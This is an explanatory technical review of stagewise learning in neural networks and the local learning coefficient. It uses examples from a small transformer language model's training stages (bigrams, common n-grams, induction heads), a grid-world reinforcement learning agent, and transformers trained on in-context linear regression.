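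On this basis they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition during training has a corresponding transition of the posterior between the same two solutions. Their free energy calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and were inconclusive for those two. The reverse does not hold, because the posterior's switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in training. The number of examples, n, also did not change during these runs. With 1,000 examples, the posterior already lies mostly in the hexagon, yet SGD moved through four-armed solutions and pentagons. If training follows the same sequence as the posterior, training time must take the place of n, and no theory explains how.

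### Stepwise learning without a posterior

Gradient descent can also proceed in steps for reasons unrelated to Bayesian inference. The best-studied case is a deep linear network that starts from very small weights. Training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. It moves slowly near each saddle and then quickly to the next. In the two-layer networks analyzed in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the network has learned the strongest few patterns in the data at each plateau, and the loss drops again when it learns one more.

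The complexity of the solution therefore rises in steps, as in the crossover argument. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise in SGD carries information about the progress of learning but leaves the movement from saddle to saddle essentially unchanged. The proofs do not yet extend to transformers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

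This weakens the case for a Bayesian explanation, since pauses followed by rises in complexity would be expected whether or not that explanation is right. It weakens the plateau rule much less, because the rule requires only pauses near distinct solutions and a measure that responds to the changes between them. Hoogland and colleagues offer a second motivation of this kind from nonlinear dynamics, where the degenerate points of a landscape shape how a system develops as it moves across it.

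### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

The most direct test since the autoencoder work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with the regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the agent's own. They proved a free energy formula of the same form for a generalized posterior over policies. The crossover occurs when n/log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret, where n is now the number of episodes. The proof covers cases such as environments without random transitions, provided the model can represent an optimal policy.

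In their experiment, a simulated mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. With some fixed probability, the cheese appears in a random cell, and otherwise it is always in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. The trained networks typically went through three policies:

- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
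- It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest path.
- It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The regret stayed roughly constant while the agent followed one policy and fell quickly when it switched to the next. Across 25 networks trained with the same settings, the mean estimated LLC was 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced two transitions most often. With other settings, some or all of the networks skipped the middle policy.

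Elliott and colleagues identified phases from plateaus in the regret, rather than from the LLC as in the transformer work. They assigned each checkpoint to a policy by how far its action probabilities were from that policy. The LLC rose at the boundaries they had drawn without it, which supports the idea that the estimate responds to a real change of solution. This gives less support to inferring a change of solution from a bend in the LLC curve, and another of their results counts against that inference. In every run, the estimated LLC gradually fell during the final phase, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Under the plateau rule, the peak at the start of such a fall would count as a boundary even though the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

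The studies also leave open how the posterior relates to SGD. Their agreement is not independent, because Daniel Murfet co-wrote the autoencoder study, the transformer study by Hoogland and colleagues, and the reinforcement learning study.

### What happens at a pause

In the autoencoder, the researchers could check that a pause occurred near a particular solution, because they knew the solutions and could recognize their shapes and losses. They cannot do this for transformers. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, separated by brief moments when the model is stable. The curves are gradual, with LM2 lasting 5,600 steps and LR2 lasting 39,000.

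The peaks and troughs, which make up half of the boundaries in the table, raise a further difficulty. Any smooth curve that rises and later falls has zero slope somewhere in between, even if the weights never slow down. At the peak at step 40,000, for example, one process that raises the regression model's LLC may have come into balance with another that lowers it. The zero slope would then mark the point where the second process begins to outweigh the first. That may still be a useful place to divide the stages, but it isn't evidence that the model has settled near a solution. A pause in a continuing rise fits the original argument better, though the tolerance can matter for boundaries of that kind.

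A single number for the whole network also does not show what its parts are doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a sharp transition in the loss need not involve an abrupt change in any one component. By the same reasoning, a whole-network number can plateau while several components change in opposite directions.

### What the estimate can register

The theory requires a local minimum, but most checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the estimator works there, but their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point (where the slope is zero), but leave the explanation to future work. In the autoencoder, the estimates for very degenerate solutions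 were sometimes negative, but still ranked the solutions correctly.

Even a perfect estimate would miss some changes, because different solutions can have the same LLC. Chen and colleagues describe two solutions whose LLC is exactly 8.5: the hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482, and a variant of the pentagon in which the bias for the neglected input is positive, with a loss of 0.0618. A model that moved from the pentagon variant to the hexagon would learn to represent a new input and its loss would fall, but its LLC would be the same before and after.

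Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their stages include every change during training. They expect plateaus to separate only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, because smaller ones don't affect the LLC enough.

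## The language model's first two stages: word pairs, then common phrases

The plateau rule divides the language model's training into five stages. For each stage, the table lists the changes in test loss and estimated LLC, and the main development that Hoogland and colleagues found.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | prediction from pairs of tokens |
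| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | use of position, common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none found |

LM1 and LM2 take up 13 per cent of the steps and account for 79 per cent of the fall in loss. LM5 takes up two thirds of the run, and none of the researchers' scores changed significantly during it. In some repeat runs the rule splits LM5 further.

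### LM1: pairs of tokens

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams in the training data, which gave them a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. They then compared the model's predictions with this table. At a position where the current token is t, the bigram score is

bigram score = −Σ q(t′ | t) · log p(t′),

where q(t′ | t) is the table's probability that t′ comes next, p(t′) is the model's probability after reading the whole text so far, and the sum runs over all 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers averaged this over 5,000 fixed positions. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the table, and a model reaches it only by predicting exactly what the table gives.

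The score reached its minimum, 0.3 nats above that entropy, around step 900. At that point, the model assigned tokens drawn from the table about three quarters of the probability the table gives them, on a geometric average.

The score has a minimum because a model must depart from the table to improve further. Suppose the table's probabilities after "Uni" are 0.6 for "ted" and 0.4 for "versity". A model that always predicts these probabilities has a score of 0.67, the entropy. A model that also uses the rest of the text might give "versity" 0.9 in an article about students, which would lower its loss on that article but raise its bigram score at that position to 1.42. The score is therefore lowest when the model is closest to predicting from the current token alone.

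In a passage from Plato, the tokens whose predictions improved most during LM1 include the second halves of "te/ll", "ab/out", "des/ire", "mot/ion" and "strugg/le" (the slash marks the break between tokens). Most of these "word pairs" are pieces of a single word.

A transformer can make such predictions with its embedding and unembedding, without its attention heads. These two matrices contain 2.56 million of the model's 3.36 million weights. The model was still unlikely to match the table exactly, because the table has 25 million entries and the vector between the two matrices has only 256. By step 900 the model had also trained on only about 92 million tokens, fewer than four for each possible pair.

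The small vocabulary may also partly explain the boundary at step 900. Hoogland and colleagues think it could have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because each bigram is much rarer in a larger vocabulary.

### LM2: position and longer sequences

To continue a sequence of three or four tokens, a model needs information about the order of the preceding tokens. A token's content does not indicate its position, since the same token can appear anywhere, so the model also has a positional embedding, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions. In the Shortformer design used here, these vectors enter only the queries and keys, so they can affect where a head attends but not what it copies.

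To find out when the model began to use its positional vectors, Hoogland and colleagues set them all to zero, which they call zero-ablation, and measured the test loss at thirteen positions between 1 and 1,000. Until the boundary at step 900, this barely changed the loss at any of those positions. After that, the gap between the loss without the vectors and the normal loss kept growing. Part of this gap could come from the zeros themselves, which the model never received in training, rather than from the missing information. That possibility does not affect the earlier result, because a model that relied on its positional vectors would have had a higher loss without them.

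The vectors also became more orderly. At step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2 per cent of the variation among them. The figure would be about 61 per cent if each vector were a small random step from the one before. This result and the regular pattern in the vectors' lengths suggest that they lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. This arrangement would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to learn longer sequences by itself.

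Hoogland and colleagues measured the learning of these sequences with an n-gram score. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so a bigram is a 2-gram. To find common ones, they used the vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 entries. Its designers built it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of tokens, so common combinations tend to come early in the list. Splitting the entries into tokens of the language model's smaller vocabulary turns the first 5,000 into single tokens and the later ones into 2-grams, 3-grams and so on. For each n, the researchers kept the first 1,000. They then calculated

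n-gram score = average loss at position n of ordinary text / average loss on the last token of the common n-grams.

If the loss is 6 nats on the third token of ordinary text and 3 nats on the third token of the common 3-grams, the score is 2. Ordinary text serves as a baseline because a model that gets better at using context in general will also get better at common n-grams. The score stays the same if both losses fall by the same proportion. The correction is imperfect because the score still rises if both losses fall by the same amount. For example, a fall from 6 and 5 nats to 4 and 3 would raise the score from 1.2 to 1.33 without any special gain on the common n-grams.

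The scores for n = 3 and n = 4 improved greatly during LM2, and Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the model memorized common n-grams in this stage. Their examples of improved predictions include "L/in/ux", "P/y/th/on", "h/on/or/able", "dat/ab/ase" and "f/ram/ew/ork". The token "on" is the obvious continuation after "P", "y" and "th", but only one of many after "th" alone. A GPT-2 token never spans two words, so the score measures how well the model completes words and parts of words, and it gives no direct evidence about phrases of several words.

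*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* describes LM2 more broadly as the learning of multigrams, which are common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent, such as an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. The study also offers a reason why the estimated LLC should rise while a model memorizes them. The researchers estimated an LLC for each attention head by perturbing only that head's weights. At the end of training, the second-layer heads that had memorized more multigrams tended to have higher estimates, while heads with a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones. This correlation fits the idea that storing many separate sequences requires more precise weights, but it comes from the heads of one layer at the end of training and doesn't show that memorization caused the rise of 22.5 during LM2.

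The same study found that these heads' roles changed later. At step 8,500, removing one particular first-layer head worsened the prediction of one set of multigrams. By step 50,000, removing it mainly worsened the prediction of closing brackets, which a second-layer head also specialized in. The researchers think that the first-layer heads stopped predicting some simple sequences and began to help the second-layer heads predict more complex ones, such as brackets within brackets. The model therefore did reorganize during the last 33,000 steps, but the shift began around the end of LM3, so it doesn't explain why LM5 should start at step 17,000.

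### The same changes in a one-layer model

A transformer with a single attention layer can learn bigrams and many multigrams, but it cannot form the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues trained one with 3,091,336 weights and measured it with the same scores. At step 900, its bigram score reached its minimum, its positional embedding began to matter, and its n-gram scores began to improve. The same three changes occurred at step 900 in the two-layer model. The researchers did most of their analysis on every hundredth step, so the timing of these changes could differ between the two models by tens of steps.

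The second layer therefore seems to have had little influence on when these changes happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* gives further evidence that it mattered little in the early stages. The paper estimates the LLCs of the two-layer model's heads twice, once on ordinary text and once with a one-layer transformer supplying the next tokens. The two sets of curves were similar at first and began to separate only around LM3. Until then, the heads had mostly learned things that a one-layer model could also learn.

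The LLC curves of the two models differ. Step 900 is the first boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, where the estimate had already levelled off once and then fallen. The three scores don't support the idea that each boundary marks the arrival of one ability. None of them shows the one-layer model gaining something at its first boundary that the two-layer model did not, and all three changed at step 900.

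Those three changes may be aspects of a single change. A model that starts to use position can start to complete longer sequences, and its predictions then depart from the bigram table. Even if they are, the one-layer model has a stage boundary that matches no known ability. Stages with the same number also need not correspond between models. The models' behaviour, which the researchers measured separately from the LLC, identifies step 900 as the same event in both.

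### Why training might linger at simple solutions

Training of deep linear networks stalls near saddle points, where the gradient is zero. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why a transformer might stay near a simple solution for a while.

They study an extension of the Markov-chain task from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Each sequence comes from its own random source, in which the next token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it. The model has to work out the source's statistics from the sequence. A k-gram estimator does this by finding earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens were the same as now, and counting what followed. In the sequence A B C B D A B, for example:

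- The 1-gram estimator uses only how often each token occurs, and gives B the highest probability, 3/7.
- The 2-gram estimator checks what followed B, and gives C and D half each.
- The 3-gram estimator checks what followed A B, and predicts C with certainty.

For a 3-gram source, the first two estimators are "sub-n-grams", simpler solutions that ignore part of the relevant history. Varre and colleagues constructed weights for a simplified two-layer transformer that implement each estimator, and proved that the gradient of the loss at these weights approaches zero as the sequence length and the size of the weights go to infinity.

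1. The gradient is an average over sequences. Each sequence contributes the error in the model's predicted probabilities multiplied by the sensitivity of the (log) prediction to a change in the weights.
2. In the k-gram solution, the heads that could fetch tokens from further back output zero, and the second layer ignores their output. Changing either of these alone has no effect while the other is still zero. The sensitivity therefore depends only on the source and the last k − 1 tokens.
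3. Among all sequences with the same source and the same last k − 1 tokens, the sensitivity is the same, so only the average error matters. A k-gram estimator predicts the average probabilities for exactly this group, which makes the average error zero.

The model's predictions are still wrong for individual sequences, but no small change to the weights would let it use the earlier tokens that could correct them. Because the sequences are finite, the counts only approximate the true probabilities, and because the weights are finite, a little attention goes to positions that do not match. Both effects leave a small gradient, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions near-stationary.

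The main experiment used the simplified model, trained on 3-gram sources with five possible tokens and sequences of 32 tokens. At first, the model's two first-layer heads attended equally to all earlier tokens. At the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a 2-gram estimator. One head then shifted to the token two places back, which gave the model the full 3-gram solution. With a 4-gram source, the plateaus occurred at the losses of the successive k-gram estimators. The theorem describes only the loss landscape, not whether training must reach these points or how long it stays there.

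Like the k-gram estimators, the language model learned bigrams before longer sequences. But it memorized its bigrams from the training data and can use them from the first word of a text, whereas the k-gram estimators count what has occurred in the current sequence.

Varre and colleagues state that the core of the proof, which does not depend on counting, applies to next-token prediction generally. A language model that predicted the bigram table exactly would also be at a stationary point if its sensitivity depended only on the current token. This condition is strict because the attention heads would have to be so inactive that changing any single weight could not bring in information from earlier tokens. Neither study tested whether the language model was near such a point at step 900, when its predictions were still 0.3 nats from the table. The theory also predicts a plateau in the loss,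 but the language model's loss curve has no distinct one there.

This account is compatible with the Bayesian explanation behind the plateau rule. When a head outputs zero and the next layer ignores it, many weights can change without affecting the loss, so a sub-n-gram solution should have a lower LLC than the full solution. A researcher could test this directly by estimating the LLC at each set of constructed weights, because the solution each one implements is known in advance.

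## Induction heads in the third and fourth stages

By step 6,500, the language model can complete common words from their first few tokens, but it has not yet formed the circuit for repeating a sequence that has appeared only once, earlier in the same text. That circuit forms mostly during LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500) and LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000).

Four of the model's sixteen attention heads end up in the circuit. Later papers number layers and heads from zero, so the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4 and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. Hoogland and colleagues count from one, so their plots label the same heads 1:2, 1:5, 2:7 and 2:8. They tracked the circuit with four scores, one each for the connection between the layers, the previous-token heads, the induction heads and the resulting ability.

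### The connection between the layers

An induction head can find the right position only if its keys contain what a previous-token head wrote there. Each head writes along at most 32 directions in the 256-dimensional residual stream, and computes its keys from at most 32. If the two sets of directions have nothing in common, the induction head cannot read the record. When they overlap, the heads "K-compose" (K stands for key). Elhage and colleagues devised a score for this:

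K-composition score = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖).

The first-layer head's W_OV turns what the head attends to into what it writes, and the second-layer head's W_QK determines how well a query matches a key. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Two unrelated random matrices of this width would score about 1/16, so only values clearly above that suggest a connection. Because the score uses only the weights, it shows that a channel exists between two heads, but not that anything useful passes through it.

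The future induction heads begin to K-compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before they behave like induction heads. At first they compose with several first-layer heads, but in later stages they keep composing with the two previous-token heads while their K-composition scores with the others drop. The early composition is therefore not specific to induction and might just as well help the model predict common n-grams. A researcher can recognize it as the start of the induction circuit only by knowing what the heads later became.

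Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit form before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. They must mean changes related to induction, since the loss fell by 1.22 nats during LM2. Even on that reading, the claim is slightly too strong, because they also note that some first-layer heads attended more to the previous token during that stage.

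### Attention to the previous token

To measure previous-token heads, Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, each beginning with a special start token. A head's previous-token matching score is the average share of attention it gives from the last position in a sequence to the position just before it. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between 2 and 6 per cent, depending on the sequence length. Random tokens contain no common phrases that could draw the head's attention, so a high score must come from the token's position.

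The score rises during LM3 in the two heads that later take part in the circuit, and keeps rising during LM4. LM3 is therefore only loosely "the stage in which previous-token heads form", because the heads are unfinished when it ends. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* gives further evidence that the future previous-token and induction heads were still involved in predicting simple multigrams at step 8,500 and took on their final roles later. By the end of training, head 0:1 mattered most for proper nouns, and head 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces.

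LM3 is also the stage in which the estimated LLC falls slightly, which Hoogland and colleagues tentatively connect with the interaction between heads.

### Attention to the matching position

The test for induction heads uses 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has a random token A somewhere in the first half, another token B directly after it, and A again in the second half. The remaining tokens are random, but never A or B. The prefix-matching score is the attention that a head at the second A gives to the earlier matching position. Evenly spread attention would give a score of about 1 per cent.

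The published descriptions disagree about which position that is. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the score, define it as attention to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, which is B. Hoogland and colleagues say in their appendix that they measured attention to the first A. As described, their score would be high for a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and low for a true induction head. The later work on individual heads found that heads 1:6 and 1:7 do attend to B, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the measurement. Anyone repeating the experiment should measure attention to B.

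The prefix-matching score of two second-layer heads increases during LM4. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must make the attended token more likely. The prefix-matching score does not measure copying, since a head could attend to the right position without making the token there more likely.

### The effect on predictions

The in-context learning score covers part of that gap by measuring what the model gains from a longer text:

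in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50.

Hoogland and colleagues average the in-context learning score over 100,000 held-out sequences. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the additional 450 tokens. For example, losses of 3.5 nats at token 50 and 3.3 at token 500 give a score of −0.2. If those losses fall to 3.3 and 2.9, the score becomes −0.4.

The score measures only the difference between the losses at the two positions. If both losses fell by half a nat, the score would stay the same, although the model had improved at both positions. If the model got worse at token 50 and nothing else changed, the score would improve. Learning the bigram table should help about equally at both positions, so the score is largely insensitive to what happens in LM1.

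During LM4, the score drops as prefix matching rises. Hoogland and colleagues also compared the model's predictions at steps 6,500 and 17,000 on the Harry Potter paragraph that Olsson and colleagues had used. At the later step, the model was better at predicting the pieces of "D/urs/ley" when the name reappeared, as one would expect from the circuit.

### Two induction heads at different times

The two induction heads form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimated the LLC of each head on computer code, where repeated names and syntax make induction especially useful. The LLC of head 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of head 1:6.

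The researchers checked this difference by disabling one head at a time. They replaced the head's output with its average, which removes the information it carries, and recalculated the in-context learning score at each checkpoint. With head 1:7 disabled, the score dropped when the curve for head 1:6 peaked, and with head 1:6 disabled, it dropped at the earlier peak of head 1:7. Each head therefore supports some in-context learning without the other, starting at a different point in training. When the researchers perturbed the weights of both heads together, the LLC curve for code peaked just as the normal in-context learning score stopped falling.

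This is the most direct evidence that these heads contribute to in-context learning in this model, because it comes from an intervention, not just from correlated curves. The heads also ended up with somewhat different roles. Their LLC estimates on ordinary text were nearly identical at the end of training, but on code the estimate for head 1:6 was clearly higher. Disabling that head most impaired predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

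### Later measurements of the same model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same language model with another measure, the susceptibility, which relates one attention head to one token in its context. The researchers randomly perturb the head's weights, making perturbations that greatly raise the overall loss unlikely. They then calculate whether the perturbations that raise the overall loss also hurt the prediction of that token more than average. If so, the susceptibility is negative, and the head supports the prediction. A positive susceptibility means that the head works against it.

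They averaged these numbers over all tokens that complete an induction pattern, such as the second "cat" in "the cat ... the cat". They excluded pairs in which the second token follows the first more than 5 per cent of the time overall, which removes most of what a bigram table could predict. The averages were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000. An increase means suppression, and in the final model the induction circuit supports these patterns while the rest of the network tends to suppress them. The rise therefore comes from outside the induction heads, and seems to reflect how the other heads adjusted to the circuit.

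Wang and colleagues also placed the tokens on a two-dimensional map, where tokens with similar susceptibilities across all sixteen heads lie close together. Induction patterns were still mixed with the other tokens at step 9,000 but formed a clear band of their own at step 17,500. Between those steps, the share of the variation in the induction tokens' susceptibilities that lay along the relevant direction rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The maps developed in much the same way in three further training runs, although different heads took on the roles in the circuit.

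These results agree roughly with the original stages. The agreement is less informative for the maps than for the curves, because the researchers chose four checkpoints for the maps to match the ends of stages. (Here they give the ends of LM3 and LM4 as steps 9,000 and 17,500, but elsewhere in the paper they put the boundary between the two stages at 8,500.) Any change between steps 9,000 and 17,500 would appear as a difference between two of the maps, whether or not it began at a boundary. Susceptibility is also closely related to the LLC. Apart from a scaling factor, it is approximately the change in a head's estimated LLC when one continuation becomes slightly more common in the data, so a systematic fault in the sampling could affect both measures.

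The maps also showed a change that nobody had been looking for. Between steps 900 and 9,000, spaces and line breaks that follow a run of other spaces separated from the other spacing tokens. By the end of training, the tokens in this group were ordered by how many spaces came before them, which suggests that the model learns to count spaces. Wang and colleagues do not have a full explanation of the mechanism. The finding shows that the list of known developments in LM2 and LM3 depends on which scores researchers thought to compute.

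Another approach measures how individual training examples influence a model's predictions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that the influence of training data on induction patterns changes suddenly as language models train, in line with known transitions. The theory behind the study allows this influence to peak sharply or change sign at a transition, rather than simply grow or shrink. An example that helps the model before the induction circuit forms might therefore hinder it afterwards.

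### What it means to form at a boundary

The table gives separate timings for the first sign of a change and the main change, because the two can be thousands of steps apart.

| Measure | First sign | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition of the future induction heads | early in LM2 | gradual, with an abrupt change of slope near step 8,500 |
| Previous-token matching | some increase in LM2 | LM3 and LM4 |
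| Susceptibilities for induction patterns | about step 2,000 | rapid from sometime before step 10,000 |
| Prefix matching | none reported before LM4 | LM4 |
| In-context learning score | none reported before LM4 | LM4 |

The sources differ slightly on the first row. Hoogland and colleagues place the start of K-composition near the start of LM2, at step 900, while Wang and colleagues place it at around step 2,000. Both seem to describe a gradual curve, which has no exact starting point.

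"Induction heads form at a stage boundary" could mean three different things:

- The boundary marks the onset. This fits step 8,500 if forming means the rise in prefix matching, but it is wrong by several thousand steps if forming means the first connection between the heads.
- The boundary marks completion. This fits step 17,000 approximately, because none of the scores changed significantly in LM5. It cannot be exact for both heads, as one matures several thousand steps before the other.
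- The heads form during a stage, between two boundaries. This is the description that Hoogland and colleagues mostly use, and it suits the induction heads and LM4 well. The circuit as a whole, though, extends over LM3 and LM4 and has roots in LM2.

The difference matters for the theory behind the plateau rule. If a plateau is a pause near a solution, the parts of the network should be roughly at rest there, but at step 8,500 previous-token matching is partway through its rise and K-composition is still increasing. The LLC curve has a trough at that step, which does not require a pause in the weights. The boundary does separate two periods with different main changes, but the measurements give no sign that the model settled into a partly formed circuit between them.

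### Comparison with the phase change of 2022

The phase change that Olsson and colleagues described came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues processes 102,400 tokens per step, so LM3 lasts from 0.67 to 0.87 billion tokens and LM4 from 0.87 to 1.74 billion. The circuit therefore formed after fewer tokens, but much later as a share of training, between 13 and 34 per cent of the way through the run, compared with the first one or two per cent for the large models of 2022.

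Neither comparison means much by itself, because the two groups used different tokenizers and training settings, and a token from a vocabulary of 5,000 covers less text than one from a vocabulary of ordinary size. The relative lengths can still be compared. The 2022 window and LM4 both last for one doubling of the number of tokens seen.

Olsson and colleagues chose their window using the slope of the in-context learning score, so that score was certain to change inside it. They discovered that induction heads formed and the bump in the loss occurred in the same window. Hoogland and colleagues set their boundaries using the LLC, without using either score, so neither score had to change during LM4.

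The bump has no obvious counterpart in the published figures for the smaller model. Its loss fell more slowly in each successive stage, by an average of 0.22 nats per thousand steps in LM2, 0.09 in LM3, 0.05 in LM4 and 0.01 in LM5. These averages could hide a short bump within a stage. Measured per doubling of the step number, the loss fell slightly faster in LM3 (0.47 nats) than in LM2 (0.43) or LM4 (0.40).

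The denser checkpoints of the later study also show the order of events. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, and warned that changes are more likely to seem simultaneous with so few. In the smaller model, the connection comes first, then attention to the previous token, then attention to the matching position together with better use of context. This order makes sense mechanically, because searching for records doesn't help a head until an earlier head has written them.

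Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the model learns at this point to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at the same time. The later work on individual heads offers some support for this. K-composition between the first-layer and second-layer multigram heads decreased during LM2 and began to rise in LM4, when the induction heads form. In the finished model, those first-layer heads helped the bracket-closing head with nested brackets, but hardly at all with simple ones. LM4 therefore contains at least two circuits that span both layers, and part of its 0.40-nat fall in loss may be unrelated to induction.

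This weakens the idea that LM4 is only the induction stage, but induction heads are still linked to in-context learning. In the small attention-only models studied in 2022, removing them began to harm in-context learning at the start of the phase change and continued to do so until the end of training.

In larger models, too, changes in attention are not all part of one event. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the formation of previous-token and induction circuits with that of attention sinks in three models with about a billion active weights each. Attention sinks are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token of the input. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on a newer collection called DCLM. For the models trained on DCLM, the study concludes that the circuits and the sinks cannot come from a single phase transition.

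### The order of solutions

Hoogland and colleagues point out that during a single training run, their two-layer model learns the same sequence of solutions that earlier researchers had found by comparing trained models of different depths. A model with no attention layers learns bigrams, a one-layer model also learns skip-trigrams (three-token patterns with a gap), and a two-layer model also learns induction.

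They also see a resemblance to the Markov-chain experiments in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, where the model forms a kind of induction head for token pairs only after passing through simpler solutions. In both cases, the solution that requires two layers working together comes last.

The simpler solutions differ in kind, however. The Markov-chain model counts tokens in the current input, while the language model spends its first two stages largely learning facts about text in general, which it stores in its weights. It is unknown whether memorized bigrams and n-grams delay the induction circuit, as the single-token solution seems to delay the better one in the Markov-chain task. One test would be to train the language model on text with its common phrases broken up and see whether LM4 begins earlier.

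## A general solution that gives way to a memorizing one

The language model memorizes common word pairs before it forms the induction circuit, which works on any text. Transformers trained on linear regression can learn in the opposite order. When their training sequences come from a limited set of regression vectors, some first learn a method that works for any vector, then replace it with one that works only for vectors in the set. Regression is a useful test for the LLC because both methods have exact formulas, so a researcher can check which one a model is closer to at any step without looking at the LLC curve.

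### The two predictors

Both methods estimate the hidden vector t from the pairs seen so far and multiply the estimate by the new input.

The ridge predictor uses a standard formula from statistics:

ridge estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, Y lists their outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least-squares regression. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few examples, and with no examples the estimate is zero.

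The dMMSE predictor (short for discrete minimum mean squared error) takes a weighted average of the M training vectors:

dMMSE estimate = Σ aₘtₘ / Σ aₘ, where aₘ = exp(−Σ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

A training vector gets a large weight aₘ if it fits the examples well. To use this formula, a model has to store the M vectors in its weights in some form.

Suppose the vectors have one component, the training set contains only −1 and +1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The model has seen one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

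- For dMMSE, the vector +1 misses the output by 0.5 and gets the weight exp(−0.25/0.25) = 0.368. The vector −1 misses it by 1.5 and gets exp(−2.25/0.25) = 0.00012. The weighted average is about 0.999.
- For ridge, the estimate is (1 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.125), or about 0.444.

If the example came from the training set, the vector +1 almost certainly produced it. In that case dMMSE is nearly exact, while ridge is off by more than 0.5. If the example came from a new vector of 0.5, ridge is off by 0.06 and dMMSE by 0.5. The difference between the two estimates shrinks with more examples. After ten examples at x = 1 with outputs that average 1, ridge gives 0.988 and dMMSE gives 1.

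Raventós, Paul and colleagues showed in 2023 that dMMSE has the lowest possible expected squared error on sequences built from the M training vectors, and that ridge has the lowest possible when every sequence has a fresh vector from the normal distribution. As M grows, the training vectors cover the space more densely and the two predictors converge. But for any finite M, a model that has learned ridge can still lower its training loss a little by specializing in the M training vectors.

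### From ridge to dMMSE during training

Raventós and colleagues also found that fully trained transformers behave like dMMSE when M is small and like ridge when M is large, with a fairly clear threshold in between. In 2024, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal noticed that at intermediate M, a model's loss on new vectors falls and then rises during training. This suggested that the models approach ridge before they turn to dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues named this the "transient ridge" phenomenon and studied it in detail.

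The transformer first learns a general solution, then replaces it with a memorizing one. This is the reverse of grokking, a better-known effect in which a network memorizes its training examples first and only much later finds a solution that generalizes.

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 models, 23 with different finite values of M and one with an unlimited supply of vectors. All 24 started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps on 1,024 sequences per step. The table shows how the loss on new vectors changed during training.

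| Task diversity M | Step with the lowest loss on new vectors | Course of that loss | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 40 | no approach to ridge | dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | 1,360 and 1,860 | partial dip, then a rise | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | 2,570 to 14,700 | falls towards ridge's loss, then rises to dMMSE's | dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | 24,900 and 29,700 | falls, then rises part of the way | in between |
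| 362 to 724 | 28,300 to 39,900 | falls and stays near ridge's loss | ridge |
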